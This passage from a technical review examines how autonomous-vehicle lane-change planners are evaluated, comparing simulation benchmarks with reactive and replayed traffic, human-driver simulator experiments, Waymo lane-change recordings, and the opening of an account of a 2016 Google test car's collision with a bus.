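
Reactive traffic removes this false alarm but can hide real danger. Suppose a reckless policy moves the ego vehicle over only 6 metres ahead of the lag vehicle, at the same speeds. A driver who takes a second to respond has 1 metre left and would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², harder than an ordinary car can. The standard IDM has no reaction time, so its simulated driver needs only about 2 m/s² and the cut-in passes the test. A real driver might brake early enough after seeing the ego vehicle drift over, but not if they were looking elsewhere.

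IDM traffic can also cause crashes that human drivers would avoid. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined low-scoring scenes from nuPlan and found four collisions at merges, which they traced to IDM vehicles that ignore the neighbouring lane even when the two lanes are about to join.

### nuPlan in replay and in reactive traffic

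nuPlan contains about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes its two kinds of traffic, log replay and IDM vehicles that follow their lanes. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision and comfort, but an at-fault collision or leaving the road reduces it to zero.

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) added a third kind of traffic, driven by SMART, a network trained on recordings to predict each vehicle's next half second of movement, taking account of vehicles in every nearby lane. The table shows some of their results on Val14, a standard selection of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes. They took the first two columns from earlier publications and ran the other tests themselves.

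| Ego vehicle driven by | Path comparison | Log replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other vehicles) | 86 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PlanTF (imitates human drivers) | 89 | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | – | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | – | 94 | 93 | 90 |

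Comparing a planner's path with a human driver's is almost useless as a safety test. PDM-Open receives no information about other vehicles, yet its paths are close enough to the human's to score 86. PDM-Closed scores half as much on that test but far more in simulation.

The planners that imitate people lost 7 or 8 points when IDM vehicles replaced the replayed traffic. The recorded human path, which the ego vehicle repeats whatever happens around it, lost 14 points because it suited the original traffic and no longer fits once the other vehicles behave differently. A planner that closely imitates the human may lose points for the same reason, so its lower score does not prove that it cannot cope with traffic that reacts.

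*CaRL* (2025) offers the related explanation that imitation planners learn from non-reactive traffic and have difficulty adapting. The scoring may also contribute. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), parts of the nuPlan score measure agreement with the human recording, so they penalise a planner for departing from that recording, however well the planner drives.

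SMART traffic lowered nearly every score further. In lane-change scenes, however, 10 of the 13 planners scored higher than in IDM traffic, mostly by less than 4 points. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to SMART vehicles responding to the ego vehicle across lanes, whereas IDM vehicles respond only to the vehicle directly ahead of them. Some of the poor lane-change results on nuPlan are therefore due to the simulated drivers rather than the planner.

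### Two learned traffic models, opposite results

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) also replaced the IDM with a learned model in *nuPlan-R*, but reached a different conclusion about which planners benefit. Both groups tested on Test14-hard, a selection of difficult nuPlan scenes.

| Ego vehicle driven by | IDM traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | SMART traffic | IDM traffic (Peng and colleagues) | nuPlan-R traffic |
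|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |

The two sets of IDM scores agree to within about a point, so the learned traffic must account for most of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues argue that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners. But the recorded human path gained 17 points, more than any planner here, although it cannot respond to anyone. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles most relevant to the ego vehicle react and the rest repeat the recording, so the traffic probably stays close to the recording overall. This favours any planner that drives as the human did.

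The change in ranking is also weak evidence about crashes. In nuPlan-R traffic, PDM-Closed avoided a serious failure, such as a severe collision or leaving the road, in 80.9% of the difficult scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%. PlanTF's higher score must come mainly from how it drove in the scenes where it avoided such failures.

### High scores without changing lanes

PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan competition even though it cannot change lanes. It follows the centre of its lane, forecasts other vehicles at constant speed, and picks the best of a small set of speed profiles. Hallgarten and colleagues searched the Val14 scenes where it did badly and found no lane change that required interaction. In some scenes the human driver had changed lanes, but the route did not require it.

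The interPlan benchmark adds vehicles, obstacles and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. Thirty of its 80 scenes require lane changes, ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while "assertive" ones react only once it has merged completely. Even in heavy traffic, the gaps between vehicles are up to 33 metres, compared with 3 metres or less in the dense merges of Saxena and colleagues.

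| Planner | Score, light traffic | Medium | Heavy | Reached the required lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 71 | 21 | 70 | 52% | 80% |
| PDM-Closed with a language model choosing manoeuvres | 81 | 48 | 80 | 43% | 87% |

In scenes designed to require a lane change, a planner that never changed lanes averaged 62. MOBIL, which accounts for how other drivers react, reached the required lane about half the time but averaged only 54, because each collision reduces a scene's score to zero. Hallgarten and colleagues found that some of its collisions happened because it wrongly expected vehicles approaching from behind to brake.

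When Hagedorn and colleagues repeated the lane changes in SMART traffic, most scores in heavy traffic fell sharply. DTPP, which plans with a tree of possible futures, dropped from 73 to 24. PDM-Closed stays in its lane but still dropped from 62 to 46, so failed merges cannot explain every loss. In light traffic, CaRL rose from 63 to 69. Each density has ten scenes, so one more crash can lower an average by up to 10 points.

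The best recent planners appear to change lanes. INTERACT, the interaction-aware planner of Distelzweig and colleagues, scored 89.07 on interPlan's lane changes in IDM traffic, well above PDM-Closed, which stayed in its lane. It scored 4.54 points higher than a version of the game-based planner from *Driving is a Game* (2025). These scores do not show how often either planner crashed.

Overall interPlan scores can't safely be compared across papers. *RAPiD* (2026) reports 30 as the best result for a learned planner, ahead of Diffusion Planner, while *GRID-Planner* (2026) gives Diffusion Planner 52.90 and its own method 57.25. One likely reason is that the benchmark exists in two sizes. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a full set of 335 scenes instead of the 80 described above. *Shift & Drift* (2026) argues that 80 handmade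 scenes are too few for thorough validation.

### Training in one kind of traffic and testing in another

Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, offers log replay and a version of the IDM in which vehicles keep to their recorded paths but adjust their speed. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) used it to train a policy for a single ego vehicle in each kind of traffic, then tested each policy in both kinds. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

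| Training traffic | Tested in log replay | Tested in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| IDM | 25.2% | 6.5% |

The policy trained in replay collided about 75% more often when tested in replay than in IDM traffic. A real driver would probably have prevented some of those additional crashes by braking. The policy trained in IDM traffic collided almost four times as often in replay as in IDM traffic. The replayed vehicles could not brake for either policy, so the larger increase suggests a fault in the IDM-trained policy. Fu and colleagues believe that it learned to rely on IDM vehicles stopping for it. Even in IDM traffic, it crashed more often than the replay-trained policy.

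These drivers were crude and covered 1.6 to 2.2 times as much of the route as the human did in the same time. That may be why replay raised collision rates here but lowered few scores on nuPlan. A planner that follows its lane at an ordinary speed stays close to the recorded path, where replayed vehicles are unlikely to hit it.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to eight types of traffic. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, selected to favor those that require a lane change or a turn. The ego vehicle scores zero on a scene unless it reaches its destination without leaving the road or causing a collision, so it can't score by just waiting.

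| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play policy | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| SMART | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| IDM | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Aggressive | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Cautious | 8 | 40 | 39 |
| Log replay | 21 | 37 | 52 |

PDM-Closed, which scored 92 on Val14 in the same paper, never exceeded 30 here. The self-play policy did best among copies of itself, causing almost no collisions. Among IDM vehicles, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. Even after vehicles were trained together, the policy's performance still depended on which vehicles it drove among, at least with the fixed reward used here.

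Cautious traffic was the hardest for PDM-Closed. Cautious drivers travel slowly and leave large gaps, so they block a planner that cannot go around them. A low score in this test can therefore mean that the ego vehicle got stuck behind slow drivers, not that it handled aggressive ones badly.

### Tests that start from camera images

Some benchmarks test the whole driving system, from camera images to steering. *NAVSIM* (2024) avoids the cost of generating new images by asking for only one plan. The system plans the next 4 seconds, the program carries out the plan without consulting it again, and the other vehicles repeat the recording. As *SimWAM* (2026) sets out, the score for each scene is

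$$\text{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ covers at-fault collisions, $DAC$ staying on the drivable area, $EP$ progress, $TTC$ time to collision and $C$ comfort. A car that makes only half the expected progress but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.79. The standard for progress comes from PDM-Closed, so a planner loses nothing by matching one that cannot change lanes.

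NAVSIM ignores certain collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary, which removes some of replay's false alarms. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the test still leaves out longer interactions and how small errors build up. The test's four seconds are also short for a merge, since the lag vehicle in the opening example takes that long to close the gap after the ego vehicle has entered.

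*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes NAVSIM's successor, in which the surrounding vehicles follow the IDM and can brake for the ego vehicle. But the ego vehicle still commits to its plan for the full 4 seconds, so it can't abandon a merge if the lag driver doesn't yield.

Scores on the successor's hard set, navhard, are much lower than on its ordinary one. *SV-WAM* (2026) attributes this to the emphasis on reactive behaviour in the second stage of the test. The scenes are also more dangerous, so the difference does not isolate the effect of reactions. *SimScale* (2025) comes closer to isolating it by changing the traffic in the simulated training data. Reactive traffic raised the navhard score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though it supplied fewer scenes. The benefit is real but small, and it applies to driving in general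 rather than to lane changes specifically.

CARLA generates its own images, so the ego vehicle can respond throughout the drive. Bench2Drive is the most common CARLA test. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes it as 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, in towns that the systems have seen in training. Bench2Drive reports a separate success rate for each of five skills, including merging.

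Merging has been among the weakest skills. In *CLEAR* (2026), three older systems succeed in 27 to 29% of merging routes and 18 to 28% of overtaking routes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists a newer system, MindDrive, at 76% for overtaking but only 33% for merging. Overtaking also requires the car to leave its lane, so crossing a lane line cannot be the main difficulty in merging. Overall success has risen further, to 72% in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

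Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if the driving score is perfect, so not all failed routes are crashes. Sources also differ on whether the other vehicles can react. Peng and colleagues classify CARLA's traffic as rule-based and reactive, but list Bench2Drive, which runs on CARLA, as non-reactive.

### Measuring whether simulated drivers are realistic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the public competition that provides the usual measure of realism. It defines realistic traffic as traffic that matches the full range of human behaviour, because a driver in the same situation might reasonably do several things. The traffic model receives one second of a recording and produces 32 versions of the next 8 seconds (*UniMM*, 2025). The score depends on how probable the real outcome is, as estimated from those 32 versions. For example,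 if the real car slowed to 10 metres per second, the model scores well if the simulated speeds are spread around 10, and badly if they all stay near 15.

The program repeats this for nine quantities. Four concern speed and acceleration, three other road users (distance to the nearest one, collisions and time to collision), and two the edge of the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes that collisions carry more weight. The combined score lies between 0 and 1, but even the recorded movements do not reach 1. In the busy scenes of BehaviorBench, the recorded movements score 0.80, SMART 0.74, the IDM 0.67 and random driving 0.41. SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 competition's scenes, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

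None of the nine quantities measures whether a lag driver made room. BehaviorBench's aggressive, normal and cautious drivers had nearly the same realism scores (0.68, 0.69 and 0.68), although PDM-Closed scored 21 among the aggressive drivers and 8 among the cautious ones. A high realism score also does not guarantee safe driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than self-play policies that used some human data, which scored 0.725.

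The competition also scores models against recordings, so it cannot test how drivers would respond to a cut-in that no human attempted. A lane-change policy that takes unusual gaps will create such situations. The 1,000 encounters have the same problem.

Simulated traffic with learned driver models reproduces some of the interaction between drivers that the IDM lacks. Peng and colleagues show their simulated drivers yielding at a junction, changing lanes and cutting in. Their traffic also matches the recorded distribution of times to collision much better than the IDM does. They give examples of yielding but do not measure whether it happens as often as in real traffic.

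Refusal to yield is harder to reproduce. Hagedorn and colleagues make SMART choose the single most probable movement every half second so that tests are repeatable. If 60% of drivers would ease off in some situation and 40% would keep going, the simulated driver eases off every time, and the ego vehicle is never tested against one who keeps going. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest testing with less predictable drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that SMART is also poorly calibrated to drivers who yield, because it collided more often among cautious and IDM vehicles when it controlled the ego vehicle in BehaviorBench.

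### What to ask of a collision rate

A collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing which vehicles could react and whether the test counts every contact or only those the ego vehicle caused. If the other vehicles replayed a recording, the rate may include crashes that a driver would have prevented, as in the Interstate 80 comparison. Even a test described as "reactive" may let only nearby vehicles react, or may not let the ego vehicle revise its plan.

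If the traffic is reactive, the next question is which driver model controlled the other vehicles. A low collision rate among simulated drivers who respond instantly is weak evidence of safety around people who need a second to react. The model should also include lag drivers who refuse to yield, whom the forced lane-change tests in the previous section left out.

Finally, the policy may have trained with the same traffic model used in the test. CaRL trained among IDM vehicles, and its score for lane changes in heavy traffic fell from 66 with IDM to 29 with SMART. Familiarity with IDM probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because PlanTF learned from recordings of human driving and its score still fell from 74 to 42. Testing a policy in several kinds of traffic, including some that were not in its training, would help to separate skill at merging from familiarity with one kind of simulated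 driver.

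## Human drivers: controlled experiments and recordings of real traffic

In the benchmarks, a formula or a trained network determines how the simulated lag drivers respond. To learn how people respond when a car moves in ahead of them, researchers put volunteers in driving simulators, where they can repeat the same merge many times, or search recordings of ordinary traffic for lane changes.

### A planner that counts on a reaction

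Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that predict-then-plan systems make automated cars defensive and hard for others to read. Their planner instead assumes that the person in the other car will choose the best response to whatever the automated car does:

$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x,u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\bigr)$$

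Here $x$ is the state of both cars, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the automated car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards. The first expression gives the person's predicted response, and the second gives the automated car's best action, given how the person is predicted to respond to each option. The researchers estimated $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's driving. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the scheme as a leader–follower game. Zhang and colleagues' leader planner makes a similar assumption.

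Because the planner includes the human driver's reaction in its optimisation, it produces manoeuvres that influence the driver. It merges in front of a person to slow them down, blocks two lanes to get them to move to a third, and backs up slightly at a junction so that they go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually. The user study suggested that people respond in the intended direction.

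How reliably drivers respond is harder to establish. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the planner to probe a driver's style or attention. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, report that that paper's evaluation had eight participants, who viewed the road from above, and systematically analysed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person yielded. If one driver in ten never yielded, a random sample of eight would contain no such driver 43% of the time. The ego vehicle in the merging game described earlier needed the other driver to yield with a probability above 91%, and eight participants are too few to establish that.

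### Two people settling who goes first

In many simulator studies a program drives one of the two vehicles, so only one side can negotiate. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had a person drive each vehicle, with nine pairs taking part. Each pair sat in the same room with a screen between them and wore noise-cancelling headsets. They watched the road from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake.

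Each run began in a tunnel, where the cars drove themselves. The participants took over at the exit, 50 metres before the merge point, where the two lanes became one. Neither driver had priority, and the cars would always collide if both kept their initial speed. The researchers varied how far ahead one car would be at the merge point, by up to 4 metres, and the difference in speed, by up to 0.8 metres per second. Each pair of participants repeated each of 11 combinations ten times, giving 990 merges across all pairs.

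The starting positions and speeds decided most of them. In five of the ten uneven combinations, the same side went first every time for every pair, leaving aside collisions, and in a sixth only one run went the other way. Siebinga and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability $p$ that the left-hand driver goes first is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.32+1.15\,h-3.41\,\Delta v$$

where $h$ is that driver's projected lead in metres and $\Delta v$ is how much faster that driver starts, in metres per second. At equal speeds, a lead of 2 metres gives a probability of 88% and a lead of 4 metres, still less than a car's length, gives 99%. A driver who starts 0.8 metres per second faster with no projected lead goes first only about 5% of the time. The faster car usually left the tunnel later, so it was behind when the negotiation started.

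A lane-change planner can therefore raise the chance that the driver behind yields by having the ego vehicle arrive further forward, so that chance is not a fixed trait of the driver. The result also casts doubt on attempts to infer personality from recordings. Siebinga and colleagues discuss an analysis by Wang and colleagues that labelled motorway drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down for it, but some of the "rude" drivers may just have been further ahead.

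The experiment probably understates differences between people, though. The researchers told participants to maintain their initial speed while preventing a collision. They also said that this was not a game or a race, so nobody gained by going first. A commuter who has priority and is late for work has more reason to hold their place. Each pair also met 110 times and could learn each other's habits.

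The participants collided 28 times, or once in every 35 merges. The penalty for a collision was a 20-second wait, slightly longer than a run. Drivers on real ramps crash far less often, so although the experiment shows how people coordinate, it is weak evidence of how often they would crash.

### Drivers decide in steps

The speed records from these merges are mostly straight lines joined by sharp corners, because drivers chose a level of acceleration or braking, held it for a while, then switched to another. Siebinga and colleagues compare this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a plan that is good enough, since the driver keeps a plan until it no longer works.

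Both drivers often acted as soon as they gained control, and usually in compatible ways, with one speeding up while the other slowed down. Apparently they had already judged in the tunnel who would go first. According to a second fitted model, evenly placed drivers needed about 1.6 seconds to get off a collision course, but only about 0.6 seconds when one had a 4-metre lead and their speeds were equal.

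This conflicts with models in which the driver keeps optimising, including the one in Sadigh and colleagues' planner. It also fits poorly with the IDM, whose acceleration changes continuously with the distance ahead. The danger is that the lag driver may stick with an old plan for longer than the planner expects. In the opening example of the theory section, where the ego vehicle enters 20 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, a lag driver who responds after 1 second must brake at 0.83 m/s² to avoid contact. The required braking rises to 1.25 m/s² if the driver responds after 2 seconds and 2.5 m/s² after 3 seconds.

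Probing is also harder to interpret because drivers make decisions in steps. If the ego vehicle drifts towards the line and the driver of the lag vehicle does not slow down, they may be refusing to yield, or may not yet have seen a reason to change plan.

A designer can allow for some of this by assuming longer and more variable delays. Some researchers have looked for a different kind of driver model. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) compares one such model, the Communication-Enabled Interaction model, with the data from this experiment.

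### The influencing planner among people who did not know

Scarì and colleagues tested the planner of Sadigh and colleagues with human drivers. Twenty people, in pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a single-lane motorway with an on-ramp and a speed limit of 80 km/h. The researchers told them that they would meet only each other, but in half of each person's 40 runs, the other car was automated.

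| Participant's position | Other vehicle | Collisions in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Human on the ramp | 2 |
| Motorway | Automated car on the ramp | 5 |
| Ramp | Human on the motorway | 1 |
| Ramp | Automated car on the motorway | 6 |

The difference is not statistically significant, and Scarì and colleagues conclude that the automated car did not significantly increase the risk of a collision. But with only 14 collisions in all, the experiment could easily miss a doubling of the rate.

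Other measurements differed more clearly between the two kinds of partner. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, whichever lane they were in. They also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt throughout each run. When the merging car crossed the line, they felt safe less often if the other car was automated.

The 20 participants were not told why the cars had different colours, but 13 noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car, an automated one, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Five of the 13 said they took the initiative in response, for instance by speeding up to merge in front, while seven became more cautious and kept their distance or let the other car go. Because people reacted to the same automated car in opposite ways, a planner that predicts a single best response will be wrong about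 one group or the other.

Some of the awkwardness may come from the set-up. The team had to re-tune the planner's reward for the new scenario, and the planner might have driven better with a different tuning. The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors. The questionnaire asked about colours directly, which may have prompted people to remember differences, and most participants were students or researchers at a technical university. Even so, this test is unusually thorough. Scarì and colleagues say that two earlier studies of lane-changing controllers with human drivers each report only single trials.

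### Reactions change with experience

A planner that allows for different kinds of driver may still assume that each driver always reacts the same way. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested that assumption with 20 people who drove a simulated car beside an automated one, and with another 11 who interacted with a drone. Existing methods of influencing people worked in the first few encounters, but over more than 25 repetitions, participants learned to avoid or ignore the machine.

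Sagheb and colleagues describe how this could happen on the road. The automated car merges in front of a driver, who slows down, and the planner then treats slowing down as the standard reaction. After several such merges, the driver may accelerate to pass the car or to stop it from merging. How drivers will change is not certain in advance. Sagheb and colleagues also suggest that an aggressive car might make people more defensive, while one that always yields might lead them to drive aggressively around it.

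Their own planner treats the driver's strategy as a hidden quantity that its actions can change. If $z_k$ is the strategy in encounter $k$ and $a_k$ is what the automated car does, the next strategy follows

$$z_{k+1}\sim P(z_{k+1}\mid z_k,a_k)$$

A planner with a fixed driver model in effect sets $z_{k+1}=z_k$. The new planner models how $z$ changes, so it can give up a small advantage in one encounter to keep drivers responsive in later ones. In the user studies, it kept its influence over people better than the methods it was compared with.

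Meeting one car 25 times in a single session is not typical of a motorway, where a driver may never meet the same car again but may meet many cars from the same fleet, all running the same policy. Adaptation would then be slower and would depend on drivers recognising the fleet. Standard simulation tests do not measure this adaptation, because each simulated driver starts every run with no memory of the last. A policy that pushes in could therefore pass thousands of these tests and perform worse after a year in the same city.

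### When drivers can tell that the car is automated

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarises several studies of how people drive near automated cars. In field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, drivers following an automated car behaved differently only when they could see that it was automated. Robotaxis with sensors on their roofs are easy to recognise. In a field test by Soni and colleagues, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated vehicles, although their car-following did not differ significantly. In recorded traffic, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud found shorter and less variable headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones.

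These findings suggest that many people expect an automated car to behave predictably and are comfortable driving close to it. But a driver who accepts a smaller gap in front of an automated car may cut in more often, and one who follows more closely leaves less room if the car has to brake just after a lane change.

But most of this work concerns how drivers follow automated cars, and Chung and colleagues note that lane changes have received little attention. Drivers who trust an automated car enough to follow it closely might be more willing to let it in, because it seems harmless, or less willing, because they are sure it will give way. The popular claim that people bully automated cars when they merge therefore needs evidence from actual merges.

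### 7,636 recorded lane changes

Chung and colleagues looked for such evidence in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of 20-second recordings from the sensors of Waymo's automated cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and other American cities. The recordings give the position of every tracked vehicle ten times a second. A program identified a lane change when the lane centre closest to a vehicle became that of the neighbouring lane. The researchers excluded turns and junctions, and kept cases with an average speed below 25 metres per second in which both the lead and the lag vehicle were visible. This left 7,636 events, each covering 5 seconds before and 5 seconds after the change.

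They then sorted the drivers with k-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups so that each case is close to its group's average. They used four measurements for the lag vehicle.

| Average for the lag vehicle | "Cooperative" group | "Defective" group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in speed from before to after (m/s) | −5.0 | +1.5 |
| Strongest acceleration (m/s²) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
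| Hardest braking (m/s²) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Variation in speed, standard deviation (m/s) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A similar sorting of the lane-changing vehicles, based on ten measurements, separated slow, gentle lane changes ("cooperative") from quick, abrupt ones. The next table shows how often each side counted as cooperative. The dataset has no encounters between two automated cars.

| Lane-changing vehicle | Lag vehicle | Events | Lane changer cooperative | Lag vehicle cooperative |
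|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5,397 | 56.9% | 25.5% |
| Human | Automated | 1,706 | 61.4% | 33.1% |
| Automated | Human | 533 | 69.0% | 32.5% |

Automated cars were more cooperative than human drivers in both roles. Human lag drivers also cooperated more often with automated lane changers than with human ones, by seven percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This appears to contradict the idea that people refuse to make room for automated cars.

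Drivers' hardest braking averaged 3.0 m/s² in the cooperative group and about 1.7 m/s² across all the lag vehicles. The cooperative group's average is almost exactly the limit that the UN regulations set for the lag driver in ordinary lane changes, and some drivers must have braked harder. Chung and colleagues warn of inaccuracies in the dataset and present the study mainly as a demonstration of method. The true values may be lower, because the hardest braking in a noisy record is often partly noise.

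### What the labels measure

"Cooperative" here means that the lag vehicle slowed down a lot, possibly for reasons unrelated to the lane change. An average drop of 5 metres per second (18 km/h) is more than most drivers need to let somebody in, but traffic approaching a red light slows that much. A driver who had to brake hard because of a reckless cut-in would also count as cooperative. The average driver in the "defective" group braked harder than 0.83 m/s², the deceleration that prevents a collision in the theory section's opening example.

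Splitting the counts by the style of the lane change strengthens this suspicion.

| Lane change | Human lag drivers cooperative, human lane changer | Human lag drivers cooperative, automated lane changer |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 28.3% | 37.5% |
| Abrupt | 21.8% | 21.2% |

The advantage of automated cars disappears after abrupt lane changes. Lag drivers also slowed down less often after abrupt changes than after gentle ones, although an abrupt cut-in ought to require more braking. One explanation is that surrounding traffic affects how both the lane changer and the lag driver are labelled. Vehicles that changed lanes gently hardly changed their speed on average, while those that changed abruptly gained 1.4 metres per second. When a queue ahead slows everybody down, both drivers are likely to look cooperative, and when the lane is speeding up, both are likely to look defective. Waymo's cars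 may therefore have an advantage simply because they change lanes more often in slowing traffic. Comparing lane changes at similar speeds, gaps and distances from the next junction would help to settle this.

The recordings also leave out drivers who refuse to yield. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only completed lane changes, and they recommend adding attempts that failed because the lag driver did not yield. Some completed lane changes also happen after a driver has refused. In one freeway encounter that Woo and Ahn reproduce, the driver in the target lane accelerated and passed, and the other car slowed down and moved in behind. By the time of the lane change, the driver who had refused was in the lead vehicle, and the lag vehicle was the next one back. The 25.5% and 32.5% are therefore not probabilities of yielding, and a planner that used them that way would repeat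 the mistake made in the 1,000 encounters.

Simulators can supply the missing cases. In *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), participants drive in the lane that another car is trying to enter. The researchers can separately vary where the merging car begins to negotiate, how strongly it slows down and how much of its lane remains. If the participant leaves no room, the merging car slows and goes in behind, and the refusal stays in the data. But guardrails on both sides discourage participants from changing lanes, as a driver in real traffic might, and a participant who misjudges the distance risks only brief discomfort.

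Simulators are better at showing what changes a driver's response, such as a lead of 2 metres or a tenth meeting with the same car. Recordings give more believable values for how hard people brake when the danger is real. Neither yet shows how often a lag driver on a real road yields to a car that moves over whether or not the moment looks favourable, which is the figure a planner most needs.

### Choosing well most of the time

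The stepwise driving in Siebinga and colleagues' merges is evidence that drivers do not optimise continuously, but they might still be rational in a weaker sense. Siebinga and colleagues note that their results agree with Kita's 1999 model, in which merging is a single decision about who goes first, based on the vehicles' positions and speeds. They say differences in personal preferences matter only when the starting positions are close. They advise caution in using game theory to predict human drivers, but accept it for vehicles that can communicate and are built to be rational.

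Chung and colleagues use a version of game theory that allows for mistakes, called quantal response equilibrium. Each driver is more likely to choose the better option, but does not always do so:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(U_C-U_D)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of cooperating, $U_C$ and $U_D$ are the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, and $\lambda$ measures how consistently the driver picks the option with the higher expected payoff. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random. At $\lambda=1.87$, the value estimated for human lag drivers facing other humans, the driver picks an option that is better by one unit 87% of the time.

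The estimate of $\lambda$ rises to 2.35 when the lane changer is automated, which Chung and colleagues interpret as more predictable behaviour. This interpretation is weakly supported because the data cannot determine $\lambda$ on its own. The model estimates the payoffs separately for each type of encounter, and doubling $\lambda$ while halving the payoffs gives the same predictions.

The researchers used the payoffs to estimate how often a lane change is a social dilemma, where both drivers would do better by cooperating but greed or fear gives each a reason not to. The lane-changing vehicle faced such a dilemma in about 4% of events and the lag vehicle in 11%. The researchers also simulated drivers who play these games repeatedly and copy successful neighbours, and cooperation increased whatever the share of automated cars. Sagheb and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned to get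 around a car designed to influence them. Those participants are better evidence of how drivers adapt, because the simulated drivers' payoffs come from the doubtful labels and their way of learning is assumed.

The model predicted totals very well. In test sets of 2,291 lane changes, it predicted 633 cooperative lag vehicles on average, and there were 631. It did much worse on individual encounters. Each encounter had four possible outcomes, depending on whether each driver cooperated, and the reported results imply that the model predicted the correct outcome about 53% of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been right 40% of the time.

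Huang and colleagues note that people's appetite for risk can change suddenly, which is a problem for models that assume a rational driver. In one model they review, most wrong predictions came from the randomness of human behaviour. Some of that apparent randomness may come from things the sensors missed, such as a glance in the mirror or a phone in the driver's hand. An automated vehicle often cannot detect these either, so its forecast should assign substantial probability to responses other than the most likely one.

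## Vehicles on the road: crash reports, investigations and company data

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving test car in Mountain View, California, moved into the path of a public bus because its software predicted that the bus would let it in. *Scenes from the streets* (2016), from Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), gives the company's account. The car was preparing to turn right off El Camino Real and had pulled over to the kerb in the right-hand lane, which was wide enough for two lines of traffic. It then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. After several vehicles had passed, it began angling back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph (3 km/h) and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph (24 km/h). Nobody was injured, according to Google's accident report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, as summarised in DW's *Google self-driving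 car 'collided' with bus* (2016).

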